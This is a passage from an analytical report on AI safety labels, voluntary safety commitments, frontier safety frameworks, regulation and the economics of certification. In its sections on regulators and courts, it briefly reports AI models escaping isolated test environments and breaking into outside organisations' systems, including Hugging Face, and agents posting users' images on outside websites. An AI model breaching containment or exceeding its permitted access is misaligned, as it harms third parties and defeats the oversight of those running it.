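*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) reports on interviews with 12 people and a survey of a census-representative sample of 302. Labels increased people's stated trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about their data, but were less sure it could settle whether a system worked well. The survey recorded what people said they would do, not what they did.

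Later research has mostly examined the word "AI" itself. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. In one round they described the mouse accurately. In another they falsely claimed that machine learning would correct jerky movements, and in a third that a sensor under the left hand would use signals such as heart rate to improve cursor control. To make the false claims believable, the researchers staged a small setup error and asked students to take off their watches.

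They measured performance with Fitts' law, which relates the difficulty of hitting a target to its distance and width. The usual formula for difficulty is log₂(distance ÷ width + 1), so a target 1 cm wide and 7 cm away has a difficulty of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Someone who takes one second to hit it has a throughput of about 3 bits per second. A better mouse should raise that figure. Each student made 675 clicks.

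Before each round, students rated from 1 to 7 how well they expected to do compared with the other set-ups. They expected to do significantly better with the supposed AI support, but their speed and accuracy did not differ measurably. Afterwards, they rated the mouse as no easier to use and the work as no lighter. The expectation result needs some caution because the question invited students to compare the set-ups, and some may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. Almost all of the students came from technical or related subjects. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium effect, so they could have missed a small one.

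Earlier experiments that von Felten and colleagues review had more mixed results. Langer and co-authors found that people judged the same system more complex and competent when it was called "AI" rather than a "computer", but in some settings also less fair and trustworthy. Leffrang and Mueller found that calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed people's opinions of it but not how far they followed its advice.

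None of these experiments compared strong and weak claims about meeting a safety standard, which is the comparison that matters most for near-miss labels. Scharowski and colleagues studied certification labels but did not vary the strength of the wording, and the studies of the word "AI" included no claims about safety standards. No participant had to decide whether "aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" meant that an auditor had visited, or whether "certified to ISO/IEC 42001" meant that anyone had tested the product.

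## Frontier AI developers as signatories of safety commitments

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, cite their signatures on public commitments and seldom rely on private badges. Governments usually help write these commitments, and they publish the signatories' names, so outsiders can easily check a signature. But a company that calls itself a signatory claims only to have made a promise, not to have kept it. It may also have signed only part of the document, or a document that lets each signatory decide what the promise requires.

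Frontier developers have had four main documents to sign since 2024.

| Document | Date | Signatories | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from a summit in Seoul | May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Left to each company |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | About two dozen companies, one of them for a single chapter | European Commission |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | President Trump and six companies | An outside evaluator working with each company |
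| Paris Call for AI safety and security | November 2026 | Six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups | Outside testing "where appropriate" |

### The Seoul commitments

The first companies to sign in Seoul included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models, and set thresholds at which risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

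That last promise is less strict than it sounds, because each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". A company may also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. These exceptions are defensible, since a precise account of how a company tests for bioweapons knowledge could help an attacker. But a reader who finds a gap in a framework cannot tell whether the company is protecting the public or has not done the work.

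The deadline had some effect, as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in the days before the Paris summit. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them Seoul signatories, which left eight signatories without one. xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models it was not yet developing, then missed its own date for the final version and published it in August 2025.

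Some signatories of the Seoul commitments had still not published a full safety framework more than a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, found that Z.ai had published no framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Both companies can still truthfully call themselves signatories.

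### Whole, partial and refused signatures in the EU

Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, can use the EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Since 2 August 2025 the Act has required them to document their models and have a policy on copyright. Developers whose models could cause large-scale harm must also assess and reduce those risks. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security is only for developers of the most powerful ones.

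OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed all three chapters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. If xAI called itself a "signatory of the EU code", the claim would be true of only that chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which could in principle comply with it better than a company that signed.

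The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act differently for developers that have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Other developers have to explain how they comply and can expect more requests for information. During the first year, the Commission treated signatories that had not fully implemented the code as acting in good faith, but that allowance has ended.

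"Signatory of the EU code" carries more weight than "signatory of the Seoul commitments" because a company that breaks the code risks an investigation. But the label doesn't mean that the Commission has checked the company. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives no presumption of conformity.

The code also leaves developers some room. They define their own risk tiers and decide which level of risk is acceptable, although they must justify their choices to the Commission. They must normally bring in independent evaluators for the most powerful models, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is practical, since few organisations can do the work, but a company could also take advantage of it by not searching very hard.

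### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. "Super intelligence" in its title is simply Trump's preferred name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" establish four layers of control:

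1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks these controls.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

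The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Some news coverage made it sound firmer. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) uses the verb "mandates" for the four layers, a near-miss label applied by a reporter rather than a company. It also quotes the signatories' view that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, and they add that they are committed to the steps whether or not a law requires them.

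The most important phrase may be "operating as intended", the test that the internal team and the outside evaluator apply to a company's controls. Because the company decides what it intends, an evaluator could truthfully report that a weak filter works as designed. The accord also has no common threshold for dangerous abilities and no deadline for appointing the evaluator. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but that puts the companies in charge of writing the rules for their own audits, much as the timber industry was in the SFI's early years.

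Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, similarly argues in Brookings' *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The signatories and the White House disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

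The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, a Turkish news report, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the first countries to sign. The ten companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Synthesia, which makes AI video presenters. A signature therefore shows little about what a particular company has to do, since a developer of models that can hack into computers signed the same text as a maker of video presenters.

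Before companies signed the Paris Call, President Macron of France had described firmer aims. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that participants in the Paris talks backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers. The text that the companies signed calls for outside testing only "where appropriate". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the signatories also promised ways to shut models down and share alerts, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The French safety group CeSIA criticised the call as too weak. Google and Meta did not sign.

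For now, a company could cite its signature on Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) without changing anything it does. The call's vagueness does have advantages. It starts from the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and six governments and ten companies could hardly have agreed on exact limits in a few weeks. Signatories can add detail later, and the call is open to new ones.

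### Two frameworks, one risk

Frontier safety frameworks have a similar structure, which can make them look like versions of a single standard. A company names a severe risk, describes a level of ability that would make a model dangerous, tests whether its models have reached that level and adds safeguards when one does. But each company defines its own levels. The table compares how OpenAI and Anthropic treated help with biological weapons in the frameworks they published in spring 2025.

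| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the level | High | CBRN-3 |
| Who might get help | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree |
| What the model would help them do | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Create or obtain, and deploy, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon |
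| What the company must then do | Add safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release | Apply its "ASL-3" safeguards against misuse and theft of the model |

The two levels are similar enough that the companies reached them at about the same time and in much the same way. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology that July. Both called this a precaution, because neither had established that its model could do what the threshold described.

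The differences still matter. OpenAI's level concerned creating a threat, while Anthropic's also covered deploying it, another obstacle for an attacker. OpenAI measured a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Neither company's requirement gave a number, such as the share of dangerous requests a filter has to block, so "sufficiently" could mean different things at the two companies.

OpenAI's framework had a High level for hacking ability, while Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for hacking and treated it as something to investigate. A model could therefore trigger extra safeguards at OpenAI that an equally capable model would not have triggered under Anthropic's written policy. Both companies have since changed their rules, so "High" and "ASL-3" may no longer mean what they did in 2025.

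Signing a safety commitment is a looser arrangement than ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which at least involves an outside auditor. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. At OpenAI, leaders could override the internal Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could stop a release without the executives' consent. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision, so in practice the threshold did not bind the company.

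### California makes companies answer for their frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, lets the state enforce a company's own framework. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" several subjects, including how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.

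Because the law uses the word "approaches," a developer has to provide a description but doesn't have to comply with any particular standard. It could probably meet the requirement by truthfully writing that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI framework and had adopted a few ideas from each. The law also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes any material change within 30 days and explains why.

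The law bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Frontier developers of any size may not mislead people about catastrophic risk from their models, which broadly means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

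On a plain reading, these rules reach some near-miss claims and miss others.

| Statement by a large frontier developer | Would SB 53 reach it? |
|---|---|
| "We follow our published safety framework" | Yes, if it is materially false or misleading |
| "Our framework draws on NIST's AI framework" | Possibly, but "draws on" is hard to disprove |
| "We signed the Seoul commitments" | No, if the company signed them |
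| "Our office assistant is aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" | Probably not, because the claim concerns neither catastrophic risk nor the company's framework |

SB 53 does not require an outside audit, which California has taken up separately in SB 813. Most smaller companies that build products on someone else's model fall outside SB 53.

An early dispute under SB 53 shows that compliance can depend on how a framework is worded. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High for cybersecurity. Fortune reported that month that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards against misalignment, meaning protection against the model itself pursuing harmful aims. The group said OpenAI's framework required these safeguards for a model rated High for cybersecurity.

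OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said its framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently on long tasks. Its proxy tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

Both sides had a point. A company that wrote an unclear rule may honestly have meant the narrower version, but if it can resolve ambiguities in its own favour after building the product, its framework restrains it very little. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which makes such cases harder to win, but it did give the Midas Project a legal basis for its complaint. Breaking a Seoul commitment would only have caused embarrassment. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by clarifying the sentence before the release.

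### What a report card found

The Future of Life Institute's latest index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute collected public documents and test results up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 points for an F to 4 for an A.

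The table lists the grades beside the signatures. The EU code column shows signatures as of August 2025, when the law's duties began.

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety framework | Seoul | EU code | White House | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes | Whole | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | Whole | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes | Whole | Yes | No |
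| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes | Refused | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No | No | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes | One chapter | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Yes | Whole | No | Yes |

The two companies that signed all four documents ranked highest, but signing was otherwise a poor predictor of rank. Mistral signed three and ranked last. Alibaba Cloud signed none and ranked above xAI, which had signed two and part of a third. This is despite the index giving some credit for signing, since the Seoul commitments and the EU code are among its indicators for information sharing. The White House accord and the Paris Call came after the grades, so neither could have affected them.

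The most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic defends its change by arguing that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while careless ones carried on. That is a reasonable argument about strategy, but the company could have made the same argument when it gave its original pledge.

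A company that makes a weaker pledge may still pause or delay training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing the training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model had gained limited internet access. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks. Neither company acted on a common threshold that outsiders could have used to predict its decision.

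The grades warrant some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and that its panel includes several researchers and advocates who share its concerns. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and the four that did not (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) received the lowest scores. They may have lost credit for private work by not answering, although a company with good practices has good reason to describe them.

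Mistral also objected that the method penalises open models. It publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so its customers can add the safety controls that suit them. The objection is fair for indicators such as protection against changes to a model's safeguards, but it does not explain the missing framework, because a company can describe how it judges severe risks before releasing a model openly.

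The finding on weakened pledges is more reliable than the grades. Anyone can check it by comparing the old and new policies, but the difference between a D- and an F depends on the judgement of seven panel members whose individual marks are confidential.

### Safety claims in front of regulators and courts

For some time, lawyers have expected voluntary promises to acquire legal force. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made an earlier set of pledges at the White House in 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that the FTC could use its power over deceptive practices to enforce those pledges, and that the promised testing would produce useful evidence.

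The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, a day after the White House accord, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation was not a response to the accord. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency had opened it in the summer and was looking at the risks AI poses to consumers.

The FTC has not accused anyone of lying. According to *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), it has not disclosed which products it is examining or whether it suspects deception, unfairness or both. Brinsa, a consultant, cites a New York Post report that the FTC was preparing orders requiring executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. The FTC also plans to ask METR for information.

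A deception case would depend on what the companies told their customers, and the FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Brinsa suggests that words such as "sandboxed", "isolated", "monitored" and "aligned" could count as testable product claims. In one set of tests, Anthropic told Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and the models got into the systems of three organisations. That false statement was not advertising, because it was made to the models. The FTC would have a much more familiar kind of case if a company told business customers that its agents ran in isolated environments when they did not.

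An unfairness case does not depend on what a company claimed. The FTC would have to show that a practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh it. General fear of powerful AI would not be enough, but actual harm to consumers might be. Brinsa points to 53 images uploaded by ChatGPT users that OpenAI's agents had posted on outside websites.

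In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceiving consumers about how safe ChatGPT was, especially for children, according to Neely (2026) in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*. Because the states are challenging what OpenAI told the public, their legal theory is close to the test for a misleading seal. No court has ruled on the accusations.

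California sued OpenAI separately on 16 November. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). This allegation concerns OpenAI's conduct more than its marketing, and the state might be able to prove it even if all of OpenAI's public statements were accurate. The eight states, however, need to prove that OpenAI's statements or omissions misled people.

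None of these cases, as reported, depends on the word "signatory" or on a claim of alignment with a standard. They do make careless safety claims riskier in general, but they may also encourage companies to make vaguer claims, because "we take safety seriously" is harder to disprove than "our agents cannot reach the internet".

### Evaluators who can publish without permission

Developers usually decide what outside evaluators can see and often control what they may publish. Anthropic announced a different arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. Neely reports that six METR staff members received company computers, office space and internal tools, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot block them. Anthropic can remove information only if it falls into categories defined in advance, and METR may publicly state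 whether it thinks a removal was justified.

This addresses a weakness of both the SOC 2 system, whose reports stay confidential, and the White House accord, which does not clearly require an evaluator to publish anything. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators to have this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, already reviews the biological risk chapter of Anthropic's risk reports. Neely's main reservation is that Anthropic still decides what falls into the redaction categories.

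METR published its first results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration. A buyer or regulator who had only the company's report would not have known this.

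Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, and a company racing its competitors would also have a commercial reason to say it. Readers have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence shows, although they know that it is missing and who removed it.

The FTC's plan to ask METR for information could complicate such arrangements. An evaluator with deep access collects the records an investigator would want, so a company's lawyers may advise against giving the next evaluator that access. The prospect did not deter Anthropic, which gave METR access two weeks after the FTC confirmed its investigation. Developers with weaker practices have more to lose, and the accord they signed leaves them free to choose a less inquisitive evaluator.

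## Why weaker labels earn trust: what the cases share and where they differ

Most buyers have no evaluator inside their suppliers, so they have to rely on what suppliers say about themselves. Suppose 100 vendors sell AI assistants to hospitals. Independent auditors have certified 20 of them to a standard, and all 20 meet it. Another 30 call themselves "aligned with" the standard, and 6 of those would pass an audit. The other 50 say nothing about it.

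A hospital that treats "certified" and "aligned" as the same claim sees 50 vendors with a good label. Of these, 26 meet the standard, so it gives each one a 52% chance of meeting it. A hospital that distinguishes the two claims gives "certified" vendors a 100% chance and "aligned" vendors a 20% chance. Suppose a hospital would pay $10,000 a year for an assistant whose vendor meets the standard and nothing for any other. Suppose also that it pays in proportion to the chance that the vendor meets the standard, and that each vendor has one customer.

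| | Certified (20 vendors) | "Aligned" (30 vendors) |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors that would pass | 20 | 6 |
| Price if hospitals tell the claims apart | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Price if hospitals read them alike | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| Effect of the confusion on each vendor | −$4,800 | +$3,200 |

The confusion moves a total of $96,000 from the certified vendors to the others. The hospitals spend $260,000 either way, and their estimate of 52% is right on average, so they have little reason to notice the problem. But a hospital that needs a compliant vendor has only about an even chance of getting one.

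Certification also stops being profitable. If an audit costs $1,000 a year, a certified vendor can drop it, write "aligned with" and still charge $5,200. It would drop even a $50 audit, because certification no longer raises its price. The 6 good vendors in the "aligned" group also lose their reason to seek certification, although careful hospitals would have paid each of them $8,000 more for it.

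The 50 silent vendors can make the claim too, since it is free. If 4 of them would pass, 30 of the 100 vendors now meet the standard and every vendor gets $3,000. Any vendor that met the standard only to win customers can stop meeting it, and the price falls again. George Akerlof described this kind of decline in 1970 using the market for used cars, where buyers who cannot identify the bad cars won't pay enough for owners of good cars to sell.

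This assumes that no hospital can tell the claims apart. If some can, the audit is worth $8,000 multiplied by their share of the market. A $1,000 audit then pays for itself if more than one hospital in eight knows the difference, and a $200 audit if more than one in forty does. Cheaper audits therefore help only if some hospitals know the difference.

### What makes a claim believable

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the economic term "credence good" for a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. Shoppers can inspect clothes before paying and judge a wine by drinking it. But a hospital that has used an AI assistant for a year may still not know whether the maker ever assessed the assistant's risks.

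Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, note that economists use "credence goods" in two senses. In one, buyers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it, as with organic food. In the other, they don't know what they need and depend on an expert seller, as with car repairs. A hospital buying AI can have both problems, because it may not know which checks matter for software that writes to patients.

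Buyers can still rely on a claim if good sellers find it worth making and bad sellers do not. This is the core of Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling. Suppose a failing vendor would have to spend $9,000 a year to meet the standard, an audit costs $1,000, and careful hospitals pay $8,000 more to a certified vendor. A vendor that already meets the standard gains $7,000 by getting certified, while a failing vendor would lose $2,000. Only the good vendors get certified, which economists call a separating equilibrium. Saying "aligned with" costs both kinds of vendor nothing, so it cannot separate them in this way.

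Legal liability can make a free claim believable if the penalty for a false one is high enough. Dulleck and colleagues tested liability in an experiment with 936 people. Some played expert sellers, who knew what each buyer needed and could supply too little, supply too much or charge for something they had not supplied. The researchers varied whether sellers had to meet the buyer's need (liability), whether buyers could see what they had received (verifiability), whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and whether sellers competed.

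In this experiment, liability made the market much more efficient, while verifiability had at best a minor effect and reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices, but without liability sellers often supplied too little. But liability here was a rule that sellers could not break. A real seller faces only a chance of a lawsuit, perhaps years later, so the threat of being sued may not have the same effect.

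### When buyers don't know how strict a label is

Sellers can also gain trust through a real seal with an easy standard. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2010) models buyers who do not know how demanding a seal is. In the model, a product has a fixed quality and the seal has a pass mark, both between 0 and 1. The firm knows both, but buyers know neither. A firm can pay a fee to use the seal only if its product meets the mark, and it earns more when buyers think its product is better.

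Suppose that quality and the pass mark are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. If no seal exists, buyers expect a quality of ½. If they know the pass mark, a seal raises their estimate to ¾ on average, and failing to earn one lowers it to ¼. If they don't know the pass mark, they learn from a seal only that the quality is the higher of two random numbers. The higher number averages ⅔ and the lower ⅓, so the seal raises their estimate of the quality to ⅔ but lowers their estimate of the pass mark from ½ to ⅓. They estimate the quality of a product without the seal at ⅓, so the gap between products with and without it shrinks from ½ to ⅓, and firms are willing to pay correspondingly less for the seal.

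Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would accept him as a member. It is strongest for a firm with a poor reputation, because buyers who see a seal on its product conclude that the seal must be easy to get. So a firm that has improved can hardly prove it if buyers already distrust it.

More seals make this worse. A buyer who cannot tell strict seals from easy ones can be sure only that the product met the easiest. By the same arithmetic, the estimate for a product with a seal falls to 0.60 with three seals on the market and 0.54 with ten, barely above the 0.5 that buyers expected when there were no seals. Firms may keep paying for seals, since buyers would think badly of a product without one, but buyers learn almost nothing from them. The market for AI badges may be heading this way, because several issuers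 cite the same well-known standards and few buyers could rank the badges by difficulty.

In the model, a reputable firm also makes a seal more convincing for the other firms that use it, and a disreputable one makes it less convincing. The second effect may help explain why some clients left Delve before anyone had proved the allegations, since its name on their reports had become a reason for doubt.

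Harbaugh and colleagues consider their model better suited to consumers than to trade buyers, who have strong reasons to find out what a standard requires. The model also assumes that no one makes false claims, so it describes a lenient AI seal better than a company that writes "aligned with" after skimming the document.

### When a weaker label does good

A weaker label can also bring in companies that would never have attempted the strict one. Fischer and Lyon modelled this in *Competing Environmental Labels*, with an environmental group and an industry association each setting one standard. The group wants the largest total improvement, and the association wants the highest profits. Firms differ in how much improvement costs them, and buyers pay more for greener products. The model assumes that labels are accurate and that buyers understand them perfectly.

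In one worked case, the environmental group acting alone sets a standard of 9 (the units are arbitrary), and 15.6% of firms adopt it. Total improvement is 9 × 0.156, or about 1.40. The industry acting alone sets a standard of 2.16 and attracts 43.2% of firms, for a total improvement of 0.93. When both labels exist, the group keeps its standard at 9, but its share of firms falls by nearly half, to 8.4%. The industry lowers its standard to 1.53 and attracts 42.3%. Total improvement is again about 1.40, because the gain from the new firms cancels out the loss from those that switched to the easier label.

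In Fischer and Lyon's simulations, a weaker rival label tended to help the environment when a few firms could improve cheaply and most could not, because the strict label could stay strict while the easier one brought in the rest. The weaker label did harm when most firms could have met the strict standard, because the two labels competed for the same firms. The environmental group sometimes responded by loosening its standard, and whenever it did, the environment ended up worse off than with the strict label alone. Industry profits were always higher with both labels than with the industry's label alone.

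AI certification probably resembles the first situation, since few companies can yet afford an audit. This supports stepped schemes such as the Cloud Security Alliance's. Fischer and Lyon (2019), in *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition*, likewise find that a label with several tiers suits a single sponsor when many producers face high costs that vary widely. But even the easier label in the 2014 model has a threshold, whereas a company can call itself "aligned" without doing anything.

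In *Misleading Labeling and Product Quality*, Lee (2022) defends loose wording on labels. In her model, a seller either prints a word such as "natural" or leaves it off, and rational buyers know that sellers stretch it. If products are spread evenly from 0 to 100 for naturalness and all of them carry the word, buyers expect a score of 50. If a court punishes every seller whose product scores below what buyers expect, those sellers drop the word. Buyers then expect 75 from the products that still carry it, so sellers scoring below 75 have to drop it too. Eventually almost nobody uses the word, buyers learn nothing from labels, and sellers have less reason to make their products more natural. Lee therefore wants courts to punish only serious exaggeration. She cites figures showing that 22.1% of food products launched in the first half of 2013 claimed to be natural, down from 30.4% in 2009.

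Lee's argument supports tolerating "aligned with" to some extent. In the hospital example, 20% of the "aligned" vendors would pass but only 8% of the silent ones, so the phrase is useful to a buyer who knows how to read it. But her result depends on labels being too short to explain anything, as on a cereal box. A software vendor can explain its claim on its website and in the sales contract.

### Free claims in a laboratory market

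In *Signaling Corporate Social Responsibility*, Etilé and Teyssier (2012) set up a small market in Paris to see how people actually behave. Each of the 22 sessions had 8 sellers and 12 buyers and ran for 20 rounds. Sellers chose a price and a production cost of at least 20 units of play money, later converted into euros. Anything a seller spent above 20 went to a real charity, and this donation stood for the product's ethical quality. Buyers had to buy at least four items per round and never learned how much a seller had donated.

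Each session followed one of four rules:

- **No label.** Buyers saw only prices.
- **Certified label.** Sellers could use a label only if they donated at least 5 per item.
- **Free claim.** Anyone could use the label, but a seller who donated less than 5 had a one-in-three chance that buyers would see a warning.
- **Free claim with reputation.** The same, except that buyers could recognise each seller from round to round.

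The table gives averages for rounds 6 to 20, after prices had settled.

| Rule | Share of sales with a label | Price with / without label | Donation with / without label | Sellers' profits compared with no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | – | 22.50 | 0.39 | – |
| Certified label | 28.4% | 27.39 / 21.31 | 5.18 / 0.05 | −4.8% |
| Free claim | 92.6% | 23.53 / 22.57 | 0.59 / 0.27 | +8.3% |
| Free claim with reputation | 64.7% | 23.16 / 20.24 | 0.66 / 0.01 | −3.7% |

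Certification split the market in two, and buyers who cared about the charities paid about 6 more for a donation of about 5. Total donations more than tripled. When claims were free, nearly every seller made them and donations hardly changed, but sellers earned more. Etilé and Teyssier attribute this to a halo effect, in which buyers judge a product more favourably because it has a label, even an uninformative one.

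The evidence for the halo is weaker than the evidence for certification. Sellers' profits rose significantly under free claims, but the average price did not. About two thirds of the labelled items under this rule sold for 21 or 22, which was too low for the seller to have donated 5, since that would have brought the seller's costs to at least 25. Buyers could have worked out that those labels were false. Many may have just wanted the cheapest item, which usually carried a label because nearly all items did.

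Reputation had a limited effect. A warning cut a seller's sales in the same round but made no significant difference in the next, even when buyers could recognise the seller. The working paper still concluded that the reputation rule separated good sellers from bad, mainly because unlabelled items were so poor. The journal version, *Signaling Corporate Social Responsibility* (Etilé and Teyssier, 2016), concludes that only third-party certification separated them.

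*Does a market with green goods voluntarily internalize externalities?* (Fernandes and Valente, 2018) reports a similar experiment, in which three buyers and three sellers traded goods, some of which harmed the other participants. False green claims were widespread. With a credible label, or with full information, truly green goods took about 20% to 25% of the market, close to the certified share in Paris. So a reliable certificate helps people who already care buy what they want, without making other people care.

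Certification had an advantage in the Paris market because it was free and never wrong. Real auditors charge fees and make mistakes, and some may sign off without testing anything.

### Seven cases compared

| Case | What was missing | Who controlled the wording | Public register | Who read the claim | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-made eco-labels | An outside audit | The seller or its industry | None | Shoppers | FTC settlements; an EU ban since September 2026 |
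| "Windows Vista Capable" | The features Microsoft promoted most | Microsoft | None | Home computer buyers | A class action that collapsed |
| "FIPS compliant" | Laboratory testing and government review | NIST | Yes, for validated modules | Federal agencies, contractors and companies | Exclusion from uses that require validation |
| SOC 2 reports sold through Delve | Real testing, according to the allegations | The AICPA, for the criteria | None for reports | Corporate customers | Lost clients and a pending lawsuit |
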